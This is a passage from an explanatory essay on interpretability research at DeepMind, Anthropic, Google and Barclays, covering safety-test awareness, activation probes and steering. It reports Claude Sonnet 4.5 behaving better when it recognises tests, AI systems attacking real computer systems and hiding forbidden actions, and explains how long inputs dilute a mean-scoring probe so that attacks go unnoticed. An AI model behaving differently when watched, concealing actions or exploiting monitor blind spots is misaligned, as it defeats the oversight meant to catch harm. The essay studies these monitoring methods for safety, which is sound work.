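DeepMind's team now starts from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest method first, even if that means only reading the model's output. The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving on Anthropic's existing safety tests, but this was less reassuring because the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction might have contained something that itself encourages misbehaviour, though DeepMind's team thinks this unlikely. The experiment required access to the model's activations.

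One reader of the post objected that asking how research will be useful steers people away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps and that not everybody believes safety depends on a deep theory of intelligence. The team agrees that part of the field should continue doing basic science, but claims that researchers already drift towards it because they enjoy it. The team admits that it finds this hard to measure.

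The team also raises a more practical objection, that researchers can optimise for the wrong task. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a badly designed test. This danger is real, but the year spent on reconstruction scores shows that work without a practical task has the same problem, since the researchers were still optimising a number and had less idea what it meant.

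Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to pursue mainly a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

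Both teams therefore want their research to be useful, as Orgad and colleagues do, but for the narrow purpose of catching and investigating dangerous behaviour in powerful models. A method that does this well may not help a loan officer who wants to know why a summary described someone's income as unstable.

### Classifiers inside Gemini

The best evidence that companies use model internals in products comes from Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

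Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running Gemini, which already computes the activations they read. Having another language model check every request could double the cost of answering it. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a checker, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two did better still, though with wide margins of error. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to the language model.

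The main difficulty was long texts. The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is a list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a request describe an attack and score +5 each, while harmless tokens score −1. In a request of 100 tokens the average is +0.2, and the probe raises an alarm. In a request of 10,000 tokens the average is about −0.99, and the same attack goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that look for the highest score anywhere in the text, or for the highest average over a short run of tokens.

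They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their requests until one gets through.

A probe's score indicates that a request resembles the attacks in the probe's training data. It doesn't explain anything, so a security researcher whom Gemini wrongly refuses would learn nothing from it. The probe is still a practical result of research on model internals, but the people who built it could train on Gemini's activations. Google's customers can't, so they can't build their own probe for, say, unsuitable financial advice.

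### A bank's experiment with open models

A company that isn't an AI lab can get the same access by using an open-weight model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), analysts at Barclays, tested probes on two such models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The models worked as agents, which carry out a task in steps and can call tools, for example to look up a share price or place a trade. Before each step, one probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool. The other predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk.

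The risk probe was right about 90.3% of the tool calls by GPT-OSS. That is only slightly better than the 88.8% a monitor would get by labelling every call "low", since 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. A better measure is that the probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and raised 20 false alarms. It could be useful as an extra warning, but a bank shouldn't make it the only check on an agent's trades. The risk labels came from keywords, so the probe learned to recognise kinds of action, such as logging in or sending messages, rather than to predict whether a particular action would do harm.

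Tatsat and Shater also had to choose between accuracy and explanation. On the main test, probes that read the raw activations were more accurate than probes that read the output of a sparse autoencoder. Tatsat and Shater still preferred the autoencoder because it lets an auditor see which concepts triggered a warning. For the risk probe, several of these concepts made sense, such as passwords and logging in. For the other probe, they included "legal and formal language" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which seem of little use to an auditor.

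They then removed the ten most important concepts for GPT-OSS, and the first probe's output changed in four of ten cases. They acknowledge that this shows what the probe depends on, not what makes the agent act. An auditor could easily confuse the two, because both sound like reasons for the agent's behaviour.

In October 2026 the trade publication Risk.net covered the work under the headline *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026). The headline goes well beyond what the tests measured, and the article's own description calls the system a "research setup". The tests used public data and agents that were not Barclays' own, so they show that people at a bank can do this kind of research, but not that the bank relies on it. An earlier paper by the same analysts, also called *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), described mechanistic interpretability as "not yet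 widely adopted".

### When a prompt works better

Companies without access to activations may be missing less than this suggests. They often want to change what a model does more than they want to understand it, for example to make a chatbot more cautious about financial advice. A lab can do this by steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to the model's activations. A customer can instead write an instruction in the prompt, or pay for further training on examples if the provider offers it. On AxBench, the 2025 benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and further training often outperformed steering.

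AxBench concerns control, so reading activations may still be useful for detecting an attack or a hidden motive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepMind's team could think of no method likely to beat steering, but sparse autoencoders did no better there than a simpler way of finding the direction to subtract. Together with the Barclays result, this suggests that when access to a model's internals helps, the simplest use is often best, though much academic work has gone into more elaborate tools.

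### Is access now the main divide?

The methods a group uses to explain a language model depend a good deal on whether it has access to the model's internals, and this access does not divide along industry and academic lines. A university group with an open-weight model can use much the same methods as the analysts at Barclays. Google can put probes into Gemini, while a company that builds a product on Gemini has to judge it from outside. Access is the most important difference between these two companies, and calling them both "industry" hides it.

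Lack of access explains only part of the gap, because many companies could have access and don't. Any of the 19 teams that van der Maden and colleagues heard from could in principle have switched to an open-weight model, but one interviewee said that no municipality has the hardware to run a language model. Orgad and colleagues add that interpretability methods require deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software, so outsiders rarely adopt them, especially when a simpler method is good enough. Access may therefore be of little use to a small team without the hardware and skilled staff.

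Access would not have prevented most of the trouble with the lender's credit model either. The lender owns that model and can see every number in it, but still struggles to write an honest letter to a refused applicant. For that kind of work, access matters less than the older difference between methods that make good papers and explanations that people can act on. Access matters most where a company needs to know something that the model's text may leave out, such as whether an agent is about to do something it shouldn't.

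Providers could narrow this part of the gap without publishing their weights by running probes for customers and returning a warning score with each answer. Customers would have to trust the provider's description of how the probe works, but they could at least test the probe by deliberately sending some bad requests and counting how many it flags.
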